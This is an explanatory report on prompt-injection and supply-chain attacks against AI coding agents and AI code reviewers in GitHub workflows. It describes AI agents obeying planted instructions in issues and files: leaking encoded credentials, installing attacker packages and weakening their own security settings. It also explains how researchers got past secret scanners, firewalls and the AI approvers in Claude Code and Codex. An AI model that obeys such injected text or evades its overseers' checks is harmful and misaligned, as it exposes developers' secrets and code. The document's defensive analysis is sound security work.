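On 17 February, someone used a compromised publishing token to release an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Developers downloaded this version about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). The damage appears to have been small, because OpenClaw is not malicious and Cline found no other changes. Cline revoked the token and replaced the release.

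RyotaK lists this incident as exploitation of a similar misconfiguration. The Hacker News reports more cautiously that the attack followed Khan's discovery but that it was unclear who was responsible. The connection is plausible, but neither account traces the token from the agent to the attacker.

### One method against three agents

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published a method for stealing credentials that worked against agents from three companies. He called it Comment and Control because the instructions arrive, and the stolen credentials leave, through GitHub. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his report.

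| Agent | What it read | Where the stolen credentials appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | In the review, as a security finding |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | In a public comment |
| GitHub's Copilot coding agent | Text in an issue that GitHub does not display | In a commit |

All three agents could run commands on a machine that held credentials. Copilot had three extra protections, and Guan got past each of them. GitHub removed secrets from the process that ran the agent's commands, but they remained in neighbouring processes. A scanner checked outgoing commits for known kinds of secret, but missed any that the agent had encoded. A firewall blocked most outside addresses, but it had to allow GitHub, where the attacker could collect the secrets.

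The vendors mostly closed specific attack routes. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, blocked one command and added security advice to its documentation. It said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google added warnings to the agent's prompt. GitHub described the problem as a known architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions. Its March roadmap had already proposed narrower access to secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

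Guan told SecurityWeek, for its article *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, that Google's agent kept the same tools. He also said his method should still work against Anthropic's agent with different wording, but this is a prediction, because he had not attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's fix.

Guan's work was a demonstration, but Microsoft has seen other people attempt prompt injection against several vendors' agents in public repositories. In one case, an AI bot followed instructions in an issue and opened a pull request that added hidden code to a documentation site. If someone had merged it, the code would have stolen visitors' login sessions. The target was a copy of a major open-source project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice.

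These attempts led Microsoft to examine Anthropic's action, where it found another gap. Anthropic had isolated the workflow's secrets from the tool that runs commands, but not from the tool that reads files. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files within a week of Microsoft's report.

### The vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026), an attacker could compromise an automated workflow through a single untrusted GitHub issue. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged had stolen secrets from the vendors' own repositories, which used the default configurations.

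Some of these flaws were in the software around the model. Gemini CLI could run commands from a file in the repository before starting its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain the agent. Codex carried an attacker's instructions from one workflow stage to the next. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* says that the Gemini flaw affected CLI versions before 0.39.1 and versions of the matching GitHub action before 0.1.22, so teams on older versions need to upgrade. Nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation at the time of disclosure.

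In November, researchers at the security company Depi reported an attack on the pipeline that publishes Codex itself. The attack began with a workflow in which Codex reads new issues and suggests labels for them. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) describe how an instruction in an issue let them run code inside the agent's sandbox. They then escaped the sandbox, read secrets from memory and tampered with a cache of files that later workflow runs reuse.

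They say this gave them control over what could be published as OpenAI's official Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month. They discuss a poisoned release only as something a real attacker could have done. OpenAI gave them permission to publish their account. Depi's customers had seen its automated warning about the workflow and assumed it was a false alarm.

A team that considers only a labelling agent's task can underestimate the damage the agent could do. Khan's attack on Cline also used a cache to get from an issue-sorting agent to the release process. A team assessing what an AI gate could damage therefore needs to include every later workflow that uses files the gate's workflow can change.

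### Stealing credentials without an AI agent

Some workflows are vulnerable to the same theft without any AI. If a workflow pastes a pull request's title directly into a shell command, the shell may run part of the title as a command. A campaign on 1 September 2026 reportedly targeted 61 repositories through such workflows.

Another campaign, which began on 11 March 2026 and came in six waves, exploited a different mistake. GitHub's pull_request_target trigger runs a workflow with the main project's privileges even when the pull request comes from a fork. The attackers looked for workflows that used this trigger and also ran code from the fork. They printed credentials into the workflow's logs and used a stolen token to look for more, according to VPN Central's *New GitHub Actions attack chain hides in fake CI updates*.

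Developers can fully fix these flaws by passing a title to the shell as a value, which the shell will not run, and by keeping untrusted code out of privileged workflows. Openwall (2026) also recommends scanners that find unsafe patterns in workflow files. An AI reviewer has no equivalent fix, because it must interpret the title to do its work. A project that runs an AI reviewer in GitHub Actions needs to deal with both problems, since an agent that resists every hidden instruction does not protect a workflow that runs the attacker's text directly.

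Limiting credentials helps whether an AI agent or a shell leaks them. A token that can only read a public repository is of little use to a thief. Openwall also suggests short-lived credentials, which limit how long a stolen one is useful.

### Restricting who can start the agent

A trigger restriction runs the agent only on pull requests from trusted authors, so an outsider's text never reaches it. The restriction stopped all nine attacks in *GitInject*, but all nine came from outsiders, so that result was almost certain. Outside contributors also get no automatic review, and in an open-source project their changes are often the ones maintainers most want help with.

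The disclosures show several ways for an outsider's text to get past such a restriction:

- The software may misidentify who is asking, as Anthropic's action did when it trusted every app.
- The text may change after the check. Before Anthropic's repair, an attacker who had obtained a token for editing issues could wait for a trusted user to open one and then rewrite it before the agent read it.
- A trusted person may start the agent on an outsider's text. In Guan's attack on Copilot, a maintainer assigned an issue that looked harmless because GitHub did not display the hidden instructions.
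- An instruction file may already be in the repository, because someone merged it before the team introduced the restriction.

An insider doesn't need any of these. The contractor in the invoice example already has write access, so their pull request would pass a check for it. Trigger restrictions work best against strangers and do much less against a dishonest colleague or a stolen account.

Asking a maintainer to approve each run has similar limits. It blocks an attack if the maintainer refuses, but if the maintainer approves, the agent reads the same text with the same credentials. The maintainer would therefore need to check the text for instructions, including hidden ones, before each AI review, even though the review was meant to save them work.

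GitHub's rules can also block an attack in ways that are easy to miss. In one experiment, Isbarov and colleagues got an agent to move a project's release label to unreviewed code in all five runs. When they repeated the attack from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow needed. A team should therefore test its restrictions both from an account with no special access and from an ordinary contributor's account.

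### Why filters for suspicious text are not a boundary

A filter can scan a pull request for injected instructions before the agent reads it, or scan the agent's output for secrets before it leaves the runner. Both kinds of filter have to recognize an attack by its content, which the attacker can keep changing.

Microsoft researchers got past two protections in one test. Claude would probably have refused an outright request to print a key, and GitHub's scanner would have recognized an unaltered key in the output. The researchers therefore presented the request as routine compliance work and had the agent alter the key slightly before printing it. An attacker could easily have restored the original key. Guan's credentials also got past GitHub's scanner because they were encoded.

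Lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness. After Guan's report, Anthropic blocked one command, but Guan pointed out that another could obtain the same information. He recommends allowing only the few tools an agent needs. This still restricts the agent, but an attacker cannot get around it by rephrasing an instruction.

Incoming text is also harder to filter in code review because honest pull requests are full of instructions. Documentation lists commands to run, tests include hostile input, and a legitimate change to an instruction file contains orders for an AI agent. The file in *GitInject* that contained an instruction for the reviewer to leave certain comparisons to another team could have described a real division of work. A filter would need information about how the project organizes its reviews to recognize the file as an attack.

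The evidence on attackers who adapt to a filter is mostly individual bypasses. RyotaK has reported around 50 ways past Claude Code's permission system, which includes much more than text filters. Isbarov and colleagues cite a large public attack competition as evidence that agents cannot yet reliably recognize malicious instructions in material they are supposed to obey. These results show that determined attackers get through, but not how often they would succeed if they could practise against a particular filter on pull requests. Wu and Nita-Rotaru did not test their comment filter against such attackers either.

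Filters are still useful for stopping crude attacks and alerting the team to attempts. Displaying or removing text that GitHub hides is especially worthwhile, since honest authors seldom need to write anything to the AI reviewer that their colleagues can't see. But when a team decides which credentials to give the reviewer, it should assume that some instructions will get past the filter.

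## Code-writing agents and the AI that approves their commands

Suppose an outsider reports that customers with unusual invoice names can no longer download their files, and blames the path check. A developer assigns the report to a coding agent, which loosens the check and opens a pull request. The change would create the vulnerability the contractor wanted, though the outsider wrote no code and needed no write access. To the rest of the team, the change looks like the developer's work.

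When a developer tells an agent to fix an issue, the instruction covers whatever the issue says, so whoever wrote the issue partly decides what the developer has asked for. The agent then reads comments, linked pages and project files, any of which can change the task again. The developer often sees only the issue at the start and the diff at the end.

### Bug reports that ask for a vulnerability

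In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) tested how well such requests work. They used a small open model to write 51 bug reports for copies of five well-known Python projects, including Django and Flask. Some were complaints that an earlier security fix had broken something, with requests to remove the fix. SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4, handled each report, and two security experts judged whether its patch did what the attacker wanted.

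| Aim of the bug report | Reports | Patches that served the aim | Flagged by the best filter | Patches that failed the project's tests | Patches where Copilot's review raised a security point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Add vulnerable code | 14 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Add test code that attacks the CI system | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Make the agent do unrelated work | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
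| Waste computing and review time | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The attacker got the intended result from 46 of the 51 reports (90%). Thirteen of those 46 only wasted effort. Of the 38 reports that aimed to damage security, 33 succeeded (87%).

Each ready-made filter flagged at most five of the malicious reports. These filters look for prompt injection or harmful intent, and a request to change code resembles neither. The best filter, OpenAI's o4-mini with a custom prompt, flagged 24. It also flagged 3 of 100 genuine reports, so if one report in 100 were malicious, it would raise about six false alarms for every attack it caught.

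Checks on the finished patches were no more dependable. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, flagged none of them. Copilot mentioned security in its review comments on 30 patches (58%), but it presented only one of those comments with high confidence. It put many of the others in a low-confidence section that readers must open themselves. A careful person would therefore have had a hint to follow up on 58% of the patches, but this does not mean the review would have stopped 58% of attacks.

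The human experts thought a closer reading would expose most of the malicious reports, since a request to send secrets to an outside server is suspicious however plausible the story. Requests to undo a security fix were harder to recognize. Tests caught half of those, which suggests an easy precaution. When developers fix a vulnerability, they can add a test that fails if it comes back.

Przymus and colleagues also stress how little the attack costs. Writing a report cost about $0.0003, filtering it $0.0027 and running the agent $0.87. An attacker could spend 30 cents on 1,000 reports and cost the project $870, but only if the agent works on every report without a person selecting them first. The study covers one agent with a 2025 model, so its success rates may not hold for newer models.

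### Instructions the developer never sees

The developer could read the request in those attacks, but attackers can also hide it in text that GitHub does not display, as Guan did in his attack on Copilot. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) demonstrated that an issue could lead Copilot to insert a backdoor once a maintainer assigned the issue to it. Even without an assignment, a developer who opened a Codespace, GitHub's online workspace, from an issue automatically gave Copilot the issue's description as a prompt. Orca Security showed that an attacker could use this to steal the repository's access token, and Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, according to The Hacker News.

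In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) measured how commercial agents respond to malicious requests in issues and related material. They created 696 malicious variants of six genuine issues from two Python projects, placing the requests in issue text, comments, source code, PDFs, websites or image descriptions. They ran each variant on six combinations of agent and model, using Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop. The agents carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 of 4,176 runs (66.5%).

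The rate depended heavily on the attacker's goal. In *IssueTrojanBench*, agents installed a disguised package in 96.6% of the relevant runs, weakened their own security settings in 84.7%, created hidden scripts in 59.8% and overloaded the machine in 24.9%. Installing packages is a routine part of coding, which may be why the agents rarely objected to it.

Attack success also varied by model: 84.8% of runs with GPT-5.3 Codex, 73.6% with GPT-5.4 and 41.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the 1,400 runs where the attack failed, the model either refused outright or distrusted the source of the request. The software around the model blocked nothing, and markers around untrusted text offered little protection. Because the agents were running autonomously, these results provide little evidence about the action approvers described below.

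Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* cautions that the 66.5% figure applies to variants of six issues under a single task prompt. Because the variants resemble one another, the 4,176 runs provide much less evidence than runs on 4,176 unrelated issues would.

An attacker gains longer-lasting influence through an instruction file, since one merged edit can affect code that the agent writes months later for an unrelated request. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) used an automated search to find text that, when added to an ordinary instruction file, steers agents towards packages the attacker chose. Leading injection detectors did not reliably identify the altered files. *Trojan Horse* (2026) tests a similar situation by giving agents normal tasks, such as fixing a bug, in repositories that contain planted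 material. The task never mentions that material, so a developer who checked their own request would find nothing wrong.

Agents do not always follow planted instructions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, and none ever followed the instruction planted in a code comment, a README (a project's introductory file) or a status response. The difference from *IssueTrojanBench* could come from the agents, the wording or how naturally the planted instruction fitted the task.

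### Why developers hand over command approval

Vendors defend action approvers by arguing that many developers had stopped reading an agent's commands before confirming them.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that they approve without reading, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they do read some requests.

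An experiment that Anthropic ran through a research vendor gives better evidence. The vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which an AI approver checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

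The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the problem, because the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may have cared less because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, even if developers were three times as careful with their own code, auto mode would catch more than twice as many dangerous commands as they would.

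Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the protection off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Python can run almost anything, so such a rule removes most of the protection.

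For these users, the realistic alternative to an AI approver is no check at all. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How the two approvers work

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the Codex mode of the same name, also called "Approve-for-me". Commands that stay within the sandbox run without review. If the agent needs to leave the sandbox, for example to reach a blocked website or write to another folder, it submits a request, which a second Codex agent approves or denies with a reason. In an illustrative sample from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the second agent approved 713 of the other 720.

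Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions by type, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Read-only tools and actions the user has already allowed under narrow rules run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can review and reverse them later. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the action. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

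| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Requests to leave the sandbox | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and file changes beyond the project folder |
| What the approver sees | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant commands and their output, and the proposed action | The user's messages and the agent's actions |
| What it does not see | The agent's hidden reasoning | The agent's own explanations and the output of its tools |
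| What happens after a refusal | The agent gets the reason and must find a safer way or ask the user | The agent gets the reason and must look for a safer way |
| When repeated refusals stop the agent | After 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | After 3 in a row, or 20 in a session |
| What happens then | Codex ends the current turn | The user takes over, or the process ends if no user is present |

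The most important difference is that Codex's approver sees tool output and Anthropic's classifier does not. When an agent opens an issue, the issue's text arrives as tool output, so an attacker's words can reach Codex's approver. Anthropic removes tool output to keep such text away from the classifier, and removes Claude's explanations so that Claude cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. As a result, the classifier lacks some useful facts. For example, if Claude tries to cancel a job, the classifier cannot tell whether Claude looked up the job number or invented it. Codex's approver can look up missing information itself, although it rarely does.

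Anthropic's separation is incomplete. The classifier also receives the project's CLAUDE.md file, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on the feature by an independent writer. An attacker who gets a change to that file merged could therefore influence both the agent and its approver.

An agent can also use the reasons for a refusal to find an acceptable alternative. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found one after more than half of refusals. A hijacked agent could use the same reasons to search for a harmful action that would be approved, so both products limit repeated attempts.

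Users can overrule some refusals. In Codex, they can approve a refused action for one retry, but the approver reviews it again and may still refuse. Claude Code's approver never allows certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, so users who want to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### How often the approvers are wrong

The next table shows how often each approver allowed actions it should have blocked. The first four results come from the vendors, and the last comes from independent researchers.

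| Approver | Test cases | Share wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injection attacks | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | 142 unsafe actions under deliberately vague instructions | 81.0% |

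The test sets differ too much to compare the products. The first figure is also imprecise because it is based on about nine mistakes in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the mistakes it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

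Anthropic also accepted that more dangerous actions would get through in exchange for fewer interruptions. The quick first pass alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Codex's 0.7% rate of wrongly allowed actions covers only attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate rose to 9.8% when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block.

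The independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used 128 prompts for tasks such as deleting old branches. Each prompt made the task's purpose clear but left its scope or risk unclear. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of Claude's 253 actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Those edits account for 51 of the 115 unsafe actions that were allowed to run. The classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it reviewed.

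The 81% does not describe ordinary use, because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous and another Claude model judged most of the actions, with human checks. But it does expose a weakness in sorting actions by type, because auto mode reviews only commands, and an agent can sometimes achieve the same effect by editing a file.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, since neither the vague tasks nor the 52 real cases involved an attacker. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's approver.

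The zero is weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears, because the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already only 0.09% with auto mode off. The test is more informative about Codex's approver, which reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a newer version of that approver shortly before Anthropic published these results.

On 26 August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that the commissioned test had not included. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack worked in three of five runs, and that a variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Each step looked reasonable on its own, which makes this kind of attack hard to catch for an approver that judges one action at a time. Willison (2026) points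 out that the classifier also allowed the malicious program to start, but blocked the clean-up command when Claude noticed the attack and tried to stop the program.

### What a command says and what it does

PromptArmor's *Codex 'Auto-review' Agent Runs Malware* describes a similar failure in Codex. A user asked Codex to help sort GitHub issues, one of which contained a hidden line from an outside contributor. Codex then asked to install a package outside the sandbox, and the approver allowed it. The package immediately ran the attacker's code with the user's full privileges.

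PromptArmor doesn't consider this a software vulnerability, because vendors openly let users choose to accept the risk. It quotes OpenAI's statement in the product documentation that the approver provides no deterministic guarantee and can make mistakes. The demonstration doesn't include a success rate, so it shows only that the attack is possible. A better approver might have stopped the attack, since sorting issues doesn't normally require installing anything.

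An attack demonstrated in June 2026 by 0DIN, Mozilla's security research network, is harder for any approver to stop. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a repository with normal setup instructions and no malicious code. Its software fails on first use and recommends a setup command. The agent runs the command to fix the error, and the command fetches harmful code from a source the attacker controls. The attacker then has the developer's access to the machine.

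An approver judges a command by its text and whatever context the approver receives, but the command's effect also depends on what files contain and what servers send when it runs. Anthropic tells its classifier to look beyond a command's text, for example by examining a script that Claude wrote earlier in the session. This does not help if the harmful code has not been downloaded yet. Even an approver that downloaded and read the code first could not be sure that the attacker's server would send the same code again.

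Going back to manual approval would not solve the problem, because people have the same blind spot. 0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute. Another option is to restrict the command while it runs. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a research system, checks system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or contact a server. The program has to make these requests however harmless the original command looked.

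An ordinary sandbox also limits what a running command can reach, and one that blocked unknown servers could have stopped the 0DIN attack. But Codex's approver decides which commands may leave the sandbox, so a wrong approval removes the protection that would have contained the damage. OpenAI advises teams that get too many approval requests to adjust the sandbox instead of making the approver more lenient. They can give the agent access to the folders it needs and allow specific routine commands, such as the one that runs the project's tests.

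## What people infer from an AI approval

Suppose Copilot approves the contractor's new path check, and the repository also requires a person's approval. When a colleague opens the pull request and sees Copilot's approval, how carefully they read the code depends on what they think that approval means.

When an AI approves a change that adds a check to keep file requests inside an invoices folder, the approval strictly means that one AI system examined one version of the change and raised no objection serious enough to stop it. The approval alone doesn't show which files the AI opened, whether it ran the code, or whether it tested a request for a file outside the folder. A colleague may still take the approval to mean that the check is secure, or that somebody has understood it.

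An approval is some evidence of safety. Suppose an AI reviewer approves 90% of harmless changes and 20% of harmful ones, and one change in 1,000 is harmful. About one in 4,500 of the changes it approves is then harmful, so the colleague has reason to feel reassured about an ordinary pull request. But the 20% rate doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps revising a change until the reviewer approves it, which worked in 32 of 33 cases in *When AI Agrees Too Much*. At that rate, harmful changes would pass at least as often as harmless ones, and the approval would give the colleague no evidence of safety.

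### The chance that both reviewers miss the flaw

If a repository requires approval from both the AI and a person, the chance that a harmful change merges is

P(merge) = P(AI approves) × P(person approves, given that the AI approved)

Suppose, again with invented rates, that the AI approves 20% of harmful changes and a person working independently approves 30%. Then 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of harmful changes merge. If the person reads less carefully after seeing the AI's approval, and approves 60% of the harmful changes that reach them, the share that merges doubles to 12%, even though the AI still approves only 20%.

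Even 12% is better than the 30% that the person would let through alone. With this AI reviewer, only 20% would merge even if the person approved everything. But if the AI is easier to fool and approves half of all harmful changes, and the person approves 60% of those, 30% merge, the same as without the AI. If an attacker can get 90% of harmful changes past the AI, 54% merge, and the team would be safer without it. A required AI approval lets more harmful changes through only if people rely on it and the AI misses enough of them.

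The formula assumes that a rejection by the AI blocks the merge. If the AI only advises, a person can approve a change that it rejected. If people do this for 10% of the harmful changes that the AI rejects, another 8% of all harmful changes merge (0.80 × 0.10), which brings the total to 20%.

Even without reliance, the person's 30% can rise if the AI has already stopped the obvious flaws and left the ones that anybody would find difficult. A team can reduce reliance by hiding the AI's verdict until the person has finished, but those flaws will still be difficult to find. To measure reliance alone, researchers would have to show people the same harmful changes with and without an AI approval. The studies below varied the AI's comments or suggested code instead, so the rise from 30% to 60% is only an illustration.

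### What AI comments do to a human reviewer

The closest experiment is in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 participants, all but one of them working developers. Participants wrote a third of the reviews from scratch and a third starting from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4). For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem. They believed this review was also automatic, but the researchers had written it and had ChatGPT rephrase it.

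| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review, presented as automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems reported, planted or not (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that drew comments, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

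Participants kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT raised and mostly commented on the parts of the code it had flagged. As a result, they reported more minor problems but no more of the serious ones. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Participants who had these reviews reached 50%, but they would have reached about 71% (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50) if they had found half of the remaining problems, as people did without help. The 71% estimate is probably too high, because ChatGPT may have found the easier problems, but the gap suggests that participants searched less once they had a list. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people inspect the code before they see the AI's comments.

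The experiment was small, and the researchers warn that it may have missed real effects. Most of the planted problems concerned maintainability, not security, and current models are much better than GPT-4. The same paper also describes an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which existing review comments helped 85 participants find certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. The danger for the invoice service is a review that comments sensibly on several other lines but not on the path check.

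Evidence from companies on how people treat AI output they can see is less worrying. In a randomized trial at Meta in late 2024, reported in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), showing reviewers AI-written patches increased the time they spent looking at a change by 5.5%. Engineers felt they had to check the patches as well as the author's code. When the team collapsed the patches by default, the increase disappeared. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many AI comments, and pull requests took longer to close on average. These results don't suggest blind acceptance, but they don't measure how many flaws got through.

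Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Of those who had encountered AI comments on pull requests, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid, a check they can't make when an AI approves a pull request without commenting.

The survey also found that 71% of developers had shifted their reviews towards higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and purpose. In interviews, some who trusted AI review to clear up defects said they worried less about working at that level. This division of labour is sensible as long as the AI catches the details. The flaw in the path check is one such detail, and the AI missed it. A colleague could miss it too, by agreeing that faster downloads are a good idea and leaving the rest to the AI.

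Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without enough checking. Psychologists have studied it well beyond software. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, in *Insecure by design?*, summarize studies in which developers who used AI to write code thought it was safer than human code and overrated their ability to spot its flaws. This makes over-reliance on AI approvals plausible, but the studies concern trust in code rather than trust in a review of code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that automation bias could undermine the human check in an AI review pipeline, but does not measure it in one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists the effect of automation bias on reviewers among the questions that still need controlled and field studies.

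### When the same model writes and reviews the code

The same formula and the same problem of independence apply when the second reader is another AI system instead of a person. A model may write code that checks a file name only as the customer typed it, then approve that code in review because of the same mistaken assumption that the check is enough. Statisticians call such mistakes correlated errors. If a model writes a certain flaw into 5% of changes and an independent reviewer misses it 20% of the time, 1% of all changes contain the flaw and pass. If the reviewer shares the mistaken assumption and misses the flaw 80% of the time, that figure rises to 4%.

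Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 AI-written pull requests that had received an AI review. In 84% of them, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. This doesn't show how often the same model wrote and reviewed the code, because a product can offer several models and two products can use the same one.

Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in 2025, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models had more correlated errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites this result and tests whether a second model helps in review. The experiment used 30 documents and code modules, apparently written by Claude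 Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors.

Two reviews by the same Claude model, in fresh sessions, found 42.7% of the errors between them. Replacing one with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the figure to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. A cheaper model from a third company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

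The overlap between reviews gives more direct evidence about independence. When the same model did two reviews, both reviews found 52.2% of the errors that at least one of them found. When different models did the reviews, the overlap was 37% to 46%. Changing the model made the reviews somewhat less alike, but far from independent. These results are tentative, because only a third of the material was code and Song could not verify all the records of the Claude reviews.

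Besides sharing blind spots, a model may favour its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models and found that they rated code patches as more correct and less risky, and approved insecure ones more often, when the patches appeared to be their own. The effect was strongest when the patch appeared in the model's previous turn. A reviewer that starts in a fresh session, with no indication of who wrote the code, avoids both cues.

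Without those cues, favouritism seems weak. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between solutions to short Python exercises without knowing who wrote them. Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's in about 64% of the same cases. Claude showed no preference for its own code over Gemini's, and DeepSeek usually preferred the other model's code. After the researchers standardized the surface style, no model showed a significant preference for its own work. Shared misunderstandings are harder to remove because they don't depend on recognizing the author.

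### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

A verdict can be correct and still mislead the person who acts on it. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a pull request that let users resume a saved AI task by supplying its identifier. The code did not check that the task belonged to the user's project, so a user who had the identifier of another project's task could read its conversation. CodeRabbit blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the page displayed secrets. If the developer had fixed only that problem, the access flaw would have remained.

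Chen and colleagues gave CodeRabbit 31 vulnerable pull requests and counted any critical or major security finding as a block. They separately recorded whether the review named the actual vulnerability. The last two rows below cover overlapping subsets of the 31 pull requests.

| Pull requests | Blocked | Actual vulnerability named |
|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 24 | 16 |
| 14 in which a necessary protection was missing | 9 | 3 |
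| 12 with previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in production software | 10 | 4 |

A third of the blocks (8 of 24) therefore had some other basis. The reviewer passed all six repaired versions the researchers gave it, so it was not simply blocking everything.

If an AI objects to a change for the wrong reason, it matters because people use that reason to decide what to fix. Once the pull request's author has fixed the reported problem, a colleague sees a security concern that was raised and resolved, and the change may look safer than if the AI had never objected. The researchers did not follow any changes through this second stage, but many of the attacks by Gong and colleagues succeeded after such a fix.

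Test scores are also inflated when a tool blocks vulnerable code for an unrelated reason. CodeRabbit's block rate was 77%, but it named the vulnerability in only 52% of cases. An attacker who fixed the unrelated problems could expect a block rate closer to 52%. *SEVRA-BENCH* addresses this by separately counting rejections that identify the underlying security problem.

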